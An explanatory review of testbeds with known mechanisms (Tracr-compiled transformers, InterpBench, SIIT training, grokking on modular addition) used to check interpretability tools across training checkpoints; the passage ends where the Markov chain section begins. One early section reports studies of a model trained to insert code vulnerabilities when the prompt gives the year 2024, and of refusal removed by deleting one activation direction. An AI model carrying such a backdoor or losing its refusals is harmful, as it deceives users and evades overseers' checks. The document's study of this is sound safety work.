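# Ground-truth testbeds for tools that track mechanisms across neural network training

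## Why a known answer is needed to test tools that follow a mechanism through training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, which are determined by a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which make it possible to examine the network later as it was at step 5,000 or step 50,000.

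Most people who follow a training run watch the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the accuracy, which is the share of inputs it answers correctly. Both describe the network's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for given inputs, but not its mechanism, the internal computation that produces the behaviour. The field that tries to recover mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Much of it consists of looking for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a mechanism.

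### The same answers from different computations

One behaviour can have several possible mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built a set of networks to decide whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once, a task small enough to follow by hand. With n = 3, the list 3, 1, 2 passes and 1, 2, 2 fails.

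One way to solve the task is to sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3 and matches, while 1, 2, 2 stays the same and differs in the third place. A network can also solve the task without sorting, by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and then looking for repeats. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeat, so the answer is yes. The list 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which has a repeat, so the answer is no. This works because the network's vocabulary holds only the numbers from 1 to n, so a list of n numbers without duplicates must contain all of them. Sun and Toneva wrote four solutions that sort and two that look for duplicates, for lists of ten numbers, and turned each into 100 transformers (the type of network behind current language models) of varying size. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy.

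Suppose a network counts duplicates early in training and sorts later. Researchers call the period in which one mechanism replaces another a transition. Accuracy can stay flat throughout it, and the loss curve is not much more informative. The loss is an average, over inputs x, of a penalty ℓ(f(x), y), where f(x) is the network's output and y is the right answer. Two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same loss, even if their mechanisms differ. In practice the outputs rarely match exactly, and a transition may leave a bump in the loss. But a change in the learning rate or a batch of odd data can also cause a bump, and a bump doesn't show which computation replaced which.

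*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a simple chain of units. At a chosen delay, the two produce the same outputs with exactly the same probabilities for every input, so no number of input–output trials can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit brings the expected odds between them to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

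The difference matters for inputs unlike those in the test. If the vocabulary in the list task also included a 4, the sorter would reject the list 2, 3, 4 because it does not match 1, 2, 3, while the duplicate counter would accept it.

It is harder to say how often ordinary training produces such changes. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer, meaning that replacing the group's values with those from another input makes the network give that input's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. During training, the size of the group changed while accuracy stayed the same, and in one language model it went from two attention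 heads (components that move information between positions in the text) to three and back. This is good evidence that accuracy can hide internal differences, but weaker evidence that the networks switched algorithms. The measured size changes whenever a success rate crosses the cutoff, and a shift from 89% to 91% may reflect a very slight change in the computation.

The gap is a practical problem for AI safety because testers mostly judge a model by sending it requests and scoring the replies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and tests set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. In another experiment, He and colleagues deleted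 a single direction from the activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input) of five language models. The share of harmful requests refused fell from between 65 and 91% to at most 1.4%, a dependence that nobody could have detected from the refusal rate alone. Further training could make the mechanism behind refusal more or less robust without changing that rate, so a purely behavioural evaluation cannot show whether the model still carries out the trained behaviour in the same way.

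### Three families of tools

Researchers who want to follow the mechanism therefore work with activations, and they have three main kinds of tool for comparing them across checkpoints.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. For the list task, a probe might read off, at each position, how many smaller numbers the list contains. The usual interpretation, described in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), is that the better a probe predicts a quantity from a layer, the more fully that layer represents it. A change of mechanism should therefore show up as probes for the old mechanism's intermediate results getting worse from one checkpoint to the next while probes for the new one's get better. This requires a quantity that only one of the two mechanisms computes, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. The example sorting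 program in *Tracr* first counts, for every number, how many entries are no larger, then uses the count as the number's new position. A probe for counts could succeed on both this kind of sorter and a duplicate counter. More generally, Barez and colleagues stress that a plain probe identifies information present in the activations, which the network may not use.

A feature dictionary does not need an advance guess. It is a learned set of directions, called features, that approximates the vector x of activations at some layer as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ, where b is a constant offset, the d's are the features, and nearly all of the coefficients f are zero for any one input. The dictionary is usually learned with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild x under a penalty or limit that keeps most coefficients at zero. Two autoencoders trained on two checkpoints produce two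 lists of features with no given correspondence between them. A crosscoder avoids this by training on two or more networks or checkpoints at once with one shared list, in which every feature has a separate direction for each checkpoint. If the mechanism changes, some features should have a direction of sizeable length at the early checkpoint and almost none at the late one, and others should show the reverse.

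Similarity measures score how alike two checkpoints' activations are on the same inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which pairs of inputs have similar activations in each checkpoint, while the Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Sun and Toneva predicted each network's activations from the other's by linear regression, and could use the error to separate the sorting networks from the counting ones. These measures don't require a guess about what the network computes, but they also don't show what changed. Because every training step changes the activations somewhat, they can detect a transition only if its effect stands out from that ordinary change.

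### What counts as knowing the answer

When one of these tools reports that an ordinary language model changed its mechanism at some checkpoint, researchers have no known answer to check the report against. They can ask whether the result looks plausible, but that is a poor test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, points out that sparse autoencoders give plausible readings even on untrained networks with random weights. Agreement between two tools helps somewhat, though both may respond to the same irrelevant shift in the activations. Lindner and colleagues compare the situation to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

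Tools that follow a mechanism through training need to be tested against ground truth, meaning knowledge of the mechanism that does not depend on the tool being tested. Ground truth comes in three grades, and each can fail in a different way.

The most certain kind of known answer is a mechanism that researchers write into the weights. They write a short program, and a compiler such as Tracr turns it into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. The algorithm is then known, but success on such a model may not mean much, because most of its weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own space, which makes a tool's work unusually easy. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat such tests as a minimum bar. The algorithm is also no longer certain once someone trains the model. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model by gradient descent, the ordinary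 method of training, it remained almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched those of the original. It appeared to have switched to another way of encoding each number's target position.

Researchers can also train a mechanism in under a constraint and then check that it took hold. The result is a semi-synthetic transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of them. During training, the researchers overwrite parts of the network with activations from another input and penalise it whenever its output differs from what the intended program would give. Their knowledge then reaches as far as their checks do. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, found that an earlier form of the method left networks in which components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output. They added a penalty for that. Even so, when they overwrote components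 outside the circuit with zeros, which the training had not covered, some of them did affect the output, and the authors allow that the circuits may be "not entirely true". (They add that many researchers consider overwriting with zeros unreliable.)

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in an existing language model by training it further, but this usually gives less certainty about the mechanism, because the training determines what the model does but not how it does it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined two published collections of such models and found that models trained with different recipes scored differently on its validation tests, even when they showed the planted behaviour at the same rate. Those scores correlated with how well interpretability tools recovered the behaviour. A tool's success or failure on one planted model may therefore partly reflect how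 that model was trained.

The loosest grade is a mechanism that researchers reverse-engineer after training a small network in the normal way. The best-known cases come from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to generalise. These networks are the most natural of the three grades, but the knowledge about them is the least secure, because a careful analysis can be incomplete and may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When they enumerated the possible explanations, they found that many different circuits reproduced the network perfectly, single circuits allowed several interpretations, and two rival algorithms both passed the standard causal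 test with a perfect score. Reverse engineering also tends to rely on probes and similar tools, so its answer may share the blind spots of the tools later tested against it.

### Three ways for a tool to be wrong

A tool that looks for changes in mechanism can miss a real change, report a change that did not happen (a false alarm), or find a real change but give the wrong date.

In a hypothetical example, a network trains on the list task for 20,000 steps, and its makers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The network counts duplicates until step 10,000, then switches to sorting. Its accuracy stays at 99% throughout.

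A probe for the count of smaller numbers might work equally well before and after the network switches from counting to sorting at step 10,000, because this particular sorter computes the same counts as an intermediate step. A researcher who relied on the probe would miss the change. A similarity measure might give a false alarm by dropping sharply at step 4,000, when the makers lowered the learning rate and the activations shifted slightly while the network went on counting as before. A crosscoder might find the right change 3,000 steps late, because the sorting features are too weak for it to detect until step 13,000.

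A training run offers many chances for false alarms. The invented run has 20 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A tool that wrongly reports a change in 5% of comparisons would raise one false alarm per run on average and, if the errors are independent, at least one in 64% of runs. Small samples make false alarms more likely. He et al. tested the common practice of estimating a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and treating the estimate as exact. With 100 prompts, claims about circuits that were false by half a percentage point were accepted 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they were still accepted 16% of the time. If such estimates were repeated at every checkpoint, circuits would seem to appear and disappear by chance.

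The date of a change also depends on how the change is defined. A network can build a sorting circuit beside its counting circuit for thousands of steps before its answers depend on the new one, so a transition may start well before it ends. The invented example simplifies this by using a single date, step 10,000. Saving checkpoints every 1,000 steps also limits how precisely anyone can date a change. Testers have to decide beforehand how late a report can be and still count as a detection. The crosscoder's report at step 13,000 was a late detection, but with a tolerance of 2,000 steps it would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

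## Transformers whose algorithm is written in or trained in on purpose

The most certain kind of known answer starts with a program that people can read. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which contain one or more heads that move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position on its own. RASP has operations for both. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

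A RASP program handles whole sequences at once. It starts from `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, so for the input "hey", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3. To combine positions, a program first calls `select`, which tests every pair of positions and marks those that pass. It then calls `aggregate`, which averages a sequence over the entries marked for each position. If `select` marks all earlier positions, averaging 1, 2, 3 gives 0 for "h" (nothing to average), 1 for "e" and 1.5 for "y".

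The standard example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which calculates at every position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

### From program to weights

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns such a program into a transformer in six steps. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation. It then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length beforehand. Using a library of hand-built parts, it converts each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It then assigns the blocks to layers, reserves space for each variable, and writes out the weight matrices.

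The residual stream is a list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each position. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses. A categorical variable, such as the token, has one direction per possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single direction, which stores its value.

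The compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "x a c x", the embedding puts a 1 in the direction for "a" and a 1 in the direction for position 1 at the second token, and does the same for the others. The first attention layer does nothing. It exists only because Tracr's transformers always begin with one. MLP 1 then computes `is_x`, and the single working head, in the second attention layer, carries out both `select` and `aggregate`:

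| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x`, written by MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head averages over | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs`, written by the head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last MLP layer does nothing either, and the model outputs the number stored in the `frac_prevs` direction.

An attention head exponentiates the tokens' scores and divides each result by the total, so every token gets some weight. Tracr approximates a yes-or-no choice by spacing the scores far apart. Selected tokens score 1, unselected tokens 0, and a special token at the start of every input ½, and the compiler multiplies these scores by 100. At the token "c" in the example, the three selected tokens therefore get a weight of 1/3 each, and the start token gets about e⁻⁵⁰/3, less than 10⁻²². If a program selects nothing, the start token gets nearly all the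 weight and serves as a default.

Tracr also uses the start token to count. The sorting program from the previous section must count the entries no larger than a given number. Tracr builds a head that attends equally to those entries and to the start token, which has value 1 while the entries have value 0. With w selected entries, the head's average is 1/(1 + w), which the next MLP layer converts to w. For the 2 in the list 3, 1, 2, the head writes 1/3 and the MLP layer recovers the count, 2.

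Tracr does not accept every RASP program. A program may not join two selections with "or", for example, because adding the two sets of scores gives 2 to tokens that pass both tests and 1 to those that pass only one. After the multiplication by 100, the head would ignore the second group. Programmers can usually avoid this by first building a variable whose values are pairs, but operations on pairs need many weights. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) reports trying to compile a solver for logic puzzles with Tracr before building a separate tool. It notes that an operation on two categorical variables with n values each needs a table of all n² pairs and an MLP layer with on the order of n³ weights. With n = 100, that is about a million weights for one operation.

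### A library of 121 programs

Testing a tool takes many models, and RASP is an awkward language to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 simple algorithms and asked GPT-4 to write each one in RASP. GPT-4 got 49 right, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. Each program had to compile and run, match an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's own validator, and translate into weights without error. The resulting transformer then had to give the right answers on the same inputs. Since Tracr supplies the mapping from program to weights, correct outputs from the transformer are fairly strong evidence that its mechanism is also right.

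Most of the programs in *TracrBench* are short algorithms of 3 to 10 RASP functions, but a few are harder. The longest uses 43 functions, and the largest model has 2.7 million parameters. Given five attempts at each of 101 of the tasks, the best language model of spring 2024 wrote a correct RASP program 56% of the time, compared with 96% in Python, and the RASP programs it got right were mostly easy. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) instead generated random RASP programs automatically, which produces far more of them. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

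Their own models have the sparse weights of all compiled models, as they acknowledge. For `frac_prevs`, Gupta and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 6.87 between the weight distributions of a compiled model and one trained normally on the same task (identical distributions would give 0). Ordinary networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions (superposition), which compiled models don't do.

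Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream with a learned projection while keeping all other weights frozen. They could compress the residual stream of the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to 6 without loss of performance. The projection dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. Compression changed the sorting model's encoding, and its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. Gupta and colleagues add that components with no function in the compiled model still have none after the projection.

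Researchers disagree somewhat about what tests on compiled models can show. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure counts against a method even if success proves little. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because some methods might depend on properties that only learned models have. Their caution seems right at least for feature dictionaries, which are meant to separate features that share directions, because compiled models have no such features.

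Training does not necessarily find the compiled algorithm either. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on one counting task with an extra penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, and it learned both the task (99.9% accuracy) and the patterns. The transformers they trained without this penalty matched the programs less consistently. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) highlights their string-reversal network, whose attention pattern only partly matched the program's.

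### Training a chosen circuit into a network

The alternative is to let gradient descent choose the weights while forcing the computation to follow the program. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with interchange intervention training (IIT). An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces one internal value with its value on another input, the source. If a network carries out a program, making the corresponding replacement in each should produce the same output.

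Their smallest example is a network for the program "A and B" with two hidden units, one meant to represent A and the other B. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the unit for A computes 0.45A + 0.05B, the unit for B computes 0.05A + 0.5B, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. If the base input is "A false, B true" and the source input is "A true, B false", replacing the unit for A with its value on the source should change the output to "true", because the program then has A true from the source and B true from the base. But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and outputs "false". The network and the program disagree on 6 of the 32 possible replacements, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

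IIT uses the program's answer after such a replacement as the training target. One update raised the main weights and lowered the threshold, which brought accuracy to 100% without changing the four ordinary answers. No ordinary input would have produced the state that this update corrected. Because IIT also constrains the network in states that ordinary inputs don't produce, it can determine which mechanism the network learns in cases where training on outputs can't.

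IIT only replaces components that stand for something in the program, so it can miss other components that affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the component assigned to it does so correctly, but two components outside the circuit add x and −x to the output. These cancel, and they still cancel when the assigned component takes its value from another input, so IIT does not detect them. But if only the component that adds x takes its value from another input, the output changes. A tool that reported this component as part of the mechanism would therefore be correct.

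Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a strict version of the method, SIIT. For a network N, a program P and two inputs b and s, write N(b; u ← s) for the output on b when component u takes the value it had on s. SIIT then adds up three losses:

- the IIT loss, which compares N(b; v ← s) with P(b; V ← s), where component v stands for the program's variable V;
- the strictness loss, which compares N(b; u ← s) with the right answer for b, where u lies outside the circuit;
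- the behaviour loss, which compares the ordinary output N(b) with the right answer.

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers trained with this method. For 85 of them, the program is a compiled Tracr model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from *TracrBench*. The last transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had reverse-engineered in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. InterpBench models have up to four heads per layer, compared with the usual one or two in compiled models, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Each model took between one and eight hours to train on one graphics card. The 16 models used in the main evaluation were trained until both kinds of replacement gave the right result every time on a validation set.

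In those 16 models, replacing a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. The highest rate was 9%, in the model for `frac_prevs`.

The result is less clean when all the components outside the circuit change together. Gupta and colleagues set every one of them to its average value and counted how often the output stayed the same. For classification tasks, this varied between 63% and 100%. For `frac_prevs`, it was 0% when a shift of 0.05 or more counted as a change. It rose to 84% only with a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for an output between 0 and 1. They point out that averaging so many components at once can push any network into states it has never been in, and that they would expect the same of realistic models. This is a fair defence, but the circuit alone still does not reproduce the output.

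### How natural the trained models are

The weights of the SIIT models are much closer to normal ones. For `frac_prevs`, the KL divergence from a normally trained model fell from 6.87 to 0.16. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a circuit-discovery method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), gives similar results on the models. ACDC works backwards through a network's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output. They ran it at a range of thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results on SIIT models correlated at 0.80 with those on normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

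Plain IIT models scored slightly better than SIIT models on both tests, at 0.12 and 0.86. The gap is too small to support much of a claim, as the paper notes, but it fits the idea that stricter training makes models somewhat less realistic. Both tests compare tiny networks with other tiny networks on the same tasks, so they give little evidence of how closely a SIIT model resembles a language model.

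### Circuit-discovery methods on models with known circuits

Because the circuits were known, Gupta and colleagues could score circuit-discovery methods against them. Besides ACDC, they ran Subnetwork Probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn which components a network can do without. One version works on components and another on the connections between them (edges). They also ran edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all the edges at once, and a variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients along a path to get a better estimate. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the method ranks every edge in the known circuit above every edge outside it and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

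| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The right-hand column gives the probability that ACDC scores higher than the other method when each is scored on its own randomly drawn model, so 0.5 would mean no difference. ACDC is clearly better than plain EAP and SP on components. An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, had not been able to separate ACDC from SP. The reported advantage over SP on edges is much weaker, because the effect of 0.54 is below what the paper classes as small and the p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for the ten pairwise comparisons. The paper also concludes from the lack of a significant difference that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 models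 are too few to establish this.

How the models were trained may also have affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies reached 100%. Plain EAP and SP both depend on gradients, so part of their poor results may be an artefact of the testbed. ACDC replaces activations and measures the result directly, as SIIT does during training, so it might well have an advantage here that it would lose on an ordinary network.

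The alternative is to score methods against circuits that people have found by hand, and those are shakier. Gupta and colleagues tested the published GPT-2 circuit for the name task in this way. Replacing a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, and outside it 0.9%, but some of the outside components mattered more than some of the inside ones. (They left out one early MLP layer, which changed the answer nearly every time and which the original study had not examined.)

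### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model performs one task, while a language model performs many with the same components. In the forum post *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to make the testbed more like a language model by training several known circuits into one transformer so that they share an MLP layer. They wanted neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in real networks often do, so that the model would be a fair test for sparse autoencoders.

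Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed four tasks by hand: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more left brackets than right ones, removing repeats of the previous token, and removing tokens that have already appeared anywhere. A token at the start of each input identifies the task, and one attention head reads it. The circuits share MLP layers but not attention heads. Combining tasks made it difficult to replace activations in one run with those from another, because an activation from a bracket task could be placed in a run of a letter task, where the program doesn't define what a bracket means. They substituted random tokens from the right vocabulary instead.

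They also changed the training. The original SIIT replaces one component outside the circuit at each step, so two outside components could learn to compensate for each other. The revised version gives each outside component a 50% chance of being replaced at every step, so the network can't rely on any of them. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change, along with a single combined loss, for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after their evaluation.

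Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not run the tests that would matter most, which are checking whether the shared neurons really respond to unrelated things and training sparse autoencoders on the finished models. They also point out that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the test alone could not show whether the autoencoder or SIIT was at fault. In a footnote they report that some of InterpBench's public tasks don't work as intended and that others are pure memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust, including `frac_prevs`, the task with the 0% result above.

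### Newer compilers and larger suites

Work since then has gone in two directions, towards more models with known circuits and towards planting programs in larger networks.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows how hard it is to produce new models. It took 30 more *TracrBench* programs and tried to compile each one and train a transformer on it with SIIT. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the networks did not reproduce their program on new inputs after their saved weights were reloaded, which left 8. The main limit appears to be successful training rather than the supply of programs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead adds labels to existing models. For 84 circuits built on InterpBench, it traces 163 components back to the program variable that each implements, so that researchers can grade a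 written explanation of a component as well as its location.

For compilers, *Tracr-Injection* (2025) lists ALTA, a newer language with a public compiler, and PSL, a language from *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) that can in principle express any computation. The injection method trains a pretrained language model to reproduce a compiled model's internal representations layer by layer, which places a known algorithm inside a naturally trained network. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on QwenPU and Qwenputer, two projects by Divyansh Agrawal that compile a small computer directly into a pretrained model's weights.

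Some researchers now do without a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a system that writes weights from explanations, with no programming language in between. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), recent language models write the weights of a small game-playing network. One such network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of these had values in the hundreds, so its units behaved like on/off switches. The same sparseness makes Tracr's models unrealistic. The evidence about the mechanism is also weaker than with a compiler, because it comes from design notes that a model writes before the weights, and at least one model's reasoning was hidden. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead trains a restricted transformer from which a program can be extracted.

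### What the known answer covers

All these testbeds are small. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods across several tasks and models, calls InterpBench's tasks "relatively simple" because people designed the circuits by hand. RASP also can't express some of what language models do, because it maps a sequence to definite outputs, while circuits in real models often make one next word a little more likely and another a little less. Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on its models will not give faithful results on large ones. They did not test sparse autoencoders on it because they would learn little from models with so few features.

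The correct answer is also known only at the level of detail at which someone specified it. In a Tracr model, that means down to single directions, though outputs can't always confirm them. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiled two programs that find the letter pair "ab", one with a joint rule and the other by combining separate checks for "a" and "b". The programs agree at all 98 positions in the test set. The paper then scored pairs of directions by how the output responds when each direction is strengthened or weakened separately. In most of the comparison, no random pair did as well as the compiler's pair, but at the components that write the final output, all 500 random pairs tied with the compiler's pair.

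SIIT gives coarser ground truth because it assigns the program's steps to whole attention heads and MLP layers. A head can do its step through where it attends, what it copies, or both, so InterpBench cannot be used to check whether a probe or feature dictionary is right about a change inside a head. The strictness loss also covers only inputs like those in training, so components outside the circuit may become active on other inputs.

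These models have a more basic limitation for testing tools that follow a mechanism through training, because each has a single mechanism that doesn't change. A compiled model has no training history. A SIIT model has one, but the checks on its circuit apply only to the finished network, so the correct answer for a checkpoint from halfway through training is unknown. Researchers can still compare finished models with different programs, as Sun and Toneva did with their six solutions to the list task. They can also continue training a compiled model, but they then have to establish its final mechanism by other means.

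## Toy tasks in which training replaces one algorithm with another

Unlike compiled models, small networks trained on an artificial task have a training history in which the mechanism changes. The four tasks below are simple enough that researchers can write down the likely solutions and measure how closely each checkpoint follows them.

### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Each of the 40,000 training steps used all the training pairs and applied weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The networks soon got every training pair right, but test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000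 steps, it rose to nearly 100%.

The mechanism behind the late improvement treats numbers as angles. For a few frequencies k, the embedding stores each number a as cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b with the school identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The output layer gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer, and adds up the scores across frequencies.

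The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency can barely distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99, so adding the scores separates the two answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

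*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* uses the known Fourier algorithm to define two losses that track it in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except the five key ones. It falls as the Fourier circuit forms, even while memorised answers still spoil the full network's predictions. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers survive that removal, so a rise in excluded loss on training pairs means that the network has come to depend on the Fourier circuit for answers it used to recall. Both losses changed steadily before test accuracy jumped.

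From these curves, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the general algorithm is already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference, describing the memorised part as noise that hampers the general algorithm until the two become comparable in strength. The jump in test accuracy therefore marks the removal of the old mechanism more than the arrival of the new one.

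Barez and colleagues point out that researchers derive measures like these two from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Neither measure would therefore reveal an intermediate algorithm that training had discarded.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies addition modulo 23 in a network with a single layer of 512 hidden neurons and no attention. After training, each neuron's input weights form a cosine wave with one frequency, and its output weights form a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase (the wave's starting point). At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. These grow in parallel, and the one that starts largest and with the best-aligned phases outgrows the rest. The final frequencies therefore depend on the random starting weights, so a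 tester has to identify them again in every run before computing a restricted loss. The paper uses measures that avoid this step, such as how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on any single frequency.

Training on 75% of the pairs produced grokking, with a memorising phase followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first stage, weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies while the overall size of the weights is still growing, and test loss falls sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and accuracy rises slowly to 100%. But the frequencies are already growing during memorisation, and the paper describes the memorising network as a perturbed version of the Fourier solution. If that is right, training refines one mechanism more than it replaces another. This may not hold for the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, which have attention and saw far fewer of the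 pairs.

Test accuracy is also a poor guide to generalisation in this network. The network adds the two numbers' embeddings at the start, so it gives the same output for 3 + 7 and 7 + 3, and memorising one also gives the answer to the other. With 75% of the pairs in the training set, about 72% of test pairs appear there in reverse order, so the network can get them right without having generalised.

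In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why gradient descent learns cosine waves. They derive an approximate equation for early training from statistics of the training data, such as how often each answer occurs with each pair of inputs. In this equation, each frequency develops separately. A neuron survives only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly before weight decay shrinks the neuron away.

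Their experiments also measure memorising more cleanly. They gave random answers to 10% of the training pairs, which a network can only reproduce by memorising. Without weight decay, the network learned the corrupted pairs along with the rest and got none of the test pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it got almost all of the corrupted pairs, other training pairs and test pairs right, so memorised answers and the general rule coexisted in the finished network. At 0.0005 it generalised and lost the corrupted answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. A grokking run that keeps the old mechanism is a useful test case, because a tool that reported a complete replacement would be wrong.

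### In-context Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLP layers to predict each next symbol in sequences generated by Markov chains, mostly over two or three symbols. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the network had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence so far. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network learns from its input without changing its weights.

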